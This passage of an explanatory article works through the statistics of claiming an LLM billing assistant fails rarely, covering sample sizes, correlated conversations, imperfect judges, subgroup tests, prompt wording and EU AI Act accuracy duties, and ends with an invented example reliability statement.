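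The 95% is a convention, and Kaur shows how a company could instead use costs to decide how strong the evidence must be. A clean run of 119 conversations would happen 4.9% of the time if the true failure rate were 2.5%, and 22% of the time if it were 1.25%. This result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.6. If the company starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, and considers accepting a bad service ten times as costly as delaying a good one, it needs a factor of ten, which takes 181 clean conversations.

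### When conversations are correlated

Suppose the company tests ten conversations from each customer. A customer on an unusual tariff may get the same wrong answer every time, so ten conversations with one customer are worth less than ten with different customers. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if a customer's conversations are independent and 1 if they all end the same way. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

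design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of conversations per customer. With ten per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the company needs about 227 clean conversations instead of 119.

Kaur warns that this is only an approximation when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each customer's failure rate varies around the average. Under this model, 170 clean conversations are enough, ten from each of 17 customers. At a correlation of 0.5, 410 conversations are needed.

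Correlations can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Turns within a conversation are also correlated. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) used 202 conversations and found that analysts who ignore this correlation get many more false positives. This is a good reason to count whole conversations rather than turns.

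Choosing one conversation from each of 119 customers removes the correlation between conversations with the same customer. But if all 119 took place on a day when the document search was working well, the service would look more reliable than it usually is, so the company should also choose conversations from several different weeks.

### When the judge misses failures

If a judge catches only 80% of serious failures and raises no false alarms, a true failure rate of 2.5% appears as 2.0%, and the company needs 149 conversations with no flagged failures. If the judge misses half of the serious failures, the company needs 239.

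Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the general rule. With a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *w*, the recorded failure rate has to be below

*w* + (*c* − *w*) × limit

False alarms increase the number of conversations needed more than misses do. If the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 3% of good conversations, the limit on the recorded rate becomes 4.9%, and even a perfect service would have a recorded rate of 3%. The company would need about 670 conversations to give that perfect service an 80% chance of passing. Having a person recheck the flagged conversations is much cheaper and removes most false alarms, though it can't recover the failures that the judge missed.

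The company also has to estimate the judge's catch rate. If it catches 16 of 20 known failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 60%, and allowing for that raises the requirement to 199 clean conversations. Finding 20 real failures in a service that fails 1% of the time would take about 2,000 conversations, so the company would probably have to plant some. Feng and colleagues' test accounts for uncertainty about the judge, but they caution that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures, and serious failures in billing conversations should be rare.

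If the company wants an estimate of the failure rate and not just a pass or fail, it can work backwards from the recorded rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for accuracy, which in terms of failures is

true failure rate = (recorded rate − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

For the grader in the first section, this turns the recorded 6.85% back into the true 5%.

### When the claim must hold for every group

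A small group of customers can have a high failure rate even if a run of 119 conversations has no failures. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, the run will include about six of their conversations, and six conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%.

To make the claim separately for five groups, the company needs 119 conversations without a failure in each group, or 595 in all. Even a good service that fails on only 0.5% of conversations has a 55% chance of passing in any one group and a 5% chance of passing in all five. Testing 308 conversations per group and allowing up to three failures in each group raises its chance of passing in all five to about 69%.

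If the company requires all five groups to pass, it needs no further correction. But if it launches for whichever groups pass, a bad service has five chances to pass. A service that fails on 2.5% of conversations in every group would pass in at least one group up to 23% of the time. Using 99% confidence for each group keeps that probability below 5% but raises the requirement to 182 failure-free conversations per group.

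These complications add up:

| Situation | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Independent conversations, perfect judge | 119 |
| Judge misses 20% of failures | 149 |
| Ten conversations per customer, correlation 0.1 | 170 |
| Both of these | 220 |
| Both, for each of five groups | 1,100 |

These figures don't account for kinds of conversation that the test left out. If 1% of real conversations are of an untested kind and might all fail, the rest have to fail less than about 1.5% of the time, and showing this takes 197 test conversations with no failures. If the untested share is 2.5% or more, no amount of testing on the other conversations can support the claim.

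### Different wordings of the same request

Customers can ask the same question in many ways. Zhao points out that a language model may answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly, whereas a calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" however a person types it. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points.

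An operational profile usually lists requests by kind, such as "customer charged twice", and leaves the wording open. Zhao would add a second set of frequencies, for how often customers word each request in each way. With invented figures:

| Wording of "charged twice" | Share | Serious failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 70% | 1% | 0.70% |
| Abbreviations and typos | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
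| Two languages mixed | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| All | | | 2.45% |

A company that tested only full sentences would report an error rate of 1%. The true rate is just under the limit, and it would rise to 3.4% if mixed-language requests grew from 5% to 10% of the total and full-sentence requests fell by the same amount.

The hard part is finding out how often customers use each wording. A model can easily produce a hundred paraphrases of a question, but that doesn't show which ones customers use, and some may change what the question means. If the company draws its test conversations at random from real use, the wordings already appear in the right proportions, and adjusting for them would count those proportions twice.

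### The research that the claim needs

Zhao sets out six strands of research:

1. Define the claim so precisely that independent assessors would count the same demands and failures.
2. Estimate the operational profile from usage records, with its gaps and uncertainty, and check whether it helps predict later failures.
3. Calibrate the judge against cases that experts have reviewed. Agreement between judges isn't enough, because they may share a bias.
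4. Measure how the failure rate varies between wordings of the same request.
5. Model the links between conversations, such as shared customers, incidents or documents.
6. Combine all of this into an upper bound and rules for reassessment. HIP-LLM, the method that estimates reliability for a stated mix of tasks, is one starting point.

Researchers have studied the individual problems, but nobody has shown that the combined method produces upper bounds that hold in later use. Zhao suggests testing it on simulated services with known failure rates as well as on real ones. The paper is about language-model services, and Zhao leaves a full method for agents to later research.

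### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to declare how accurate their systems are. These duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions for use to include:

- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with the metrics
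- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- when appropriate, performance for the particular people or groups the system is meant for
- any changes that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance and updates it needs

The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that accuracy must be appropriate and consistent throughout a system's life, and that the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

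These duties cover several parts of Zhao's claim, but neither article requires a sample size, a confidence bound, an operational profile or an expiry date for the evidence. As the articles are worded, a provider could declare 97% accuracy and name two circumstances that lower it without giving the accuracy in either. Technical standards may require more, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

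The duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The law firm Steptoe says the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027.

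A billing assistant that only answers questions probably isn't high-risk, but one that also judges whether customers are creditworthy enough for a payment plan could be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies decide such cases. Most companies with a billing assistant would therefore make Zhao's claim voluntarily or because a customer demanded it.

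### Objections to the claim

The obvious objection is that grading takes too long. If a person spends five minutes on each conversation, 119 conversations take about ten hours and 1,100 take 92. A large company can spare the time, but a small firm with 200 billing disputes a year can't collect enough conversations for five groups. It could accept a looser limit, such as 5%, which requires only 59 clean conversations, or it could keep a person checking the replies.

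To address the cost, Zhao proposes lighter monitoring between full assessments. For example, staff could grade 50 random conversations a month and investigate if they find two or more serious failures. If the failure rate rose to 5%, they would have a 72% chance of noticing within a month. If the rate stayed at an acceptable 1%, they would still get a false alarm in about 9% of months, or a two-in-three chance of at least one a year. Staff should therefore check a larger sample after an alarm before anyone withdraws the service.

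Privacy rules may also keep a company from storing or reading customers' conversations. It can still build an operational profile by recording only the kind of request, the language and how the conversation ended. Grading is harder, because someone has to read what the assistant wrote. If the company grades only the conversations of customers who consent, those customers may differ from the rest. It can use a range of possible profiles to allow for some of this, but Zhao accepts that sometimes the data don't support the claim.

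Frequent updates are a more serious problem. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. Partial retesting works well for a new refund policy, which affects only questions about refunds. But a new model can affect every answer, so the company would need to repeat the full test. With monthly updates, 92 hours of grading per test comes to about 1,100 hours a year. The company could keep the old model until a new one passes, but only if its supplier allows that. If not, the reliability claim may be about a version that is no longer in use.

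Buyers also want to compare products, and two claims about different customers aren't comparable. Zhao would therefore keep benchmark scores and publish them beside the claim. A buyer can use the scores to choose two or three products, then test each on the same sample of the buyer's own conversations. Claims would also be easier to compare if they all gave the same basic facts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that reported how far the trials depended on one another.

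### An example statement

The company, service and figures in the example statement below are all invented. The company planned to launch for whichever groups passed, so it used 99% confidence for each group.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Service | Billing assistant 4.2 of a broadband company. Answers questions and recommends handovers; can't change accounts. |
| Version | Model, instructions, settings, policy documents, search, filters, permissions and routing as of November 1, 2026. Grading rules: version 3. |
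| Customers | Home and small-business customers who write in English or Spanish. Shares come from 60,000 conversations in August–October 2026. |
| One demand | One billing dispute, from the first message to an answer, a handover, 24 hours of silence or 20 turns. A correct handover is a success. An abandoned conversation is graded on the replies given. |
| Serious failure | Severity 3 or above: materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private information, or a false statement that a dispute is resolved. |
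| Acceptance rule | Set before testing: for each group, the 99% upper bound must be below 2.5%. |
| Test | 400 random conversations per group in a supervised pilot in November 2026, one per customer, spread over four weeks. Memory cleared between conversations. |
| Judge | Trained staff graded every conversation. They caught 57 of 60 planted failures, so the bounds assume that they catch at least 87%. |
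| Decision | Accepted for four groups. Staff handle disputes from small businesses that write in Spanish. |
| Not covered | Phone calls, other languages, tariffs launched after November 1, and deliberate attacks. |
| Monitoring | Staff grade 50 random conversations a month. Two serious failures lead to a larger sample. |
| Expires | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the service, grading rules or judges change, or if any group's share moves by more than five percentage points. |
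| Benchmark score | 88% on a public customer-service test, for comparison with other products. Not used in the decision. |

| Customer group | Share of conversations | Serious failures in 400 | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, monthly plan, English | 55% | 1 | 1.9% | Accepted |
| Home, prepaid, English | 18% | 2 | 2.4% | Accepted |
| Small business, English | 12% | 0 | 1.3% | Accepted |
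| Home, Spanish | 10% | 2 | 2.4% | Accepted |
| Small business, Spanish | 5% | 9 | 5.3% | Not accepted |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | | | Recorded failure rate: 0.4% |
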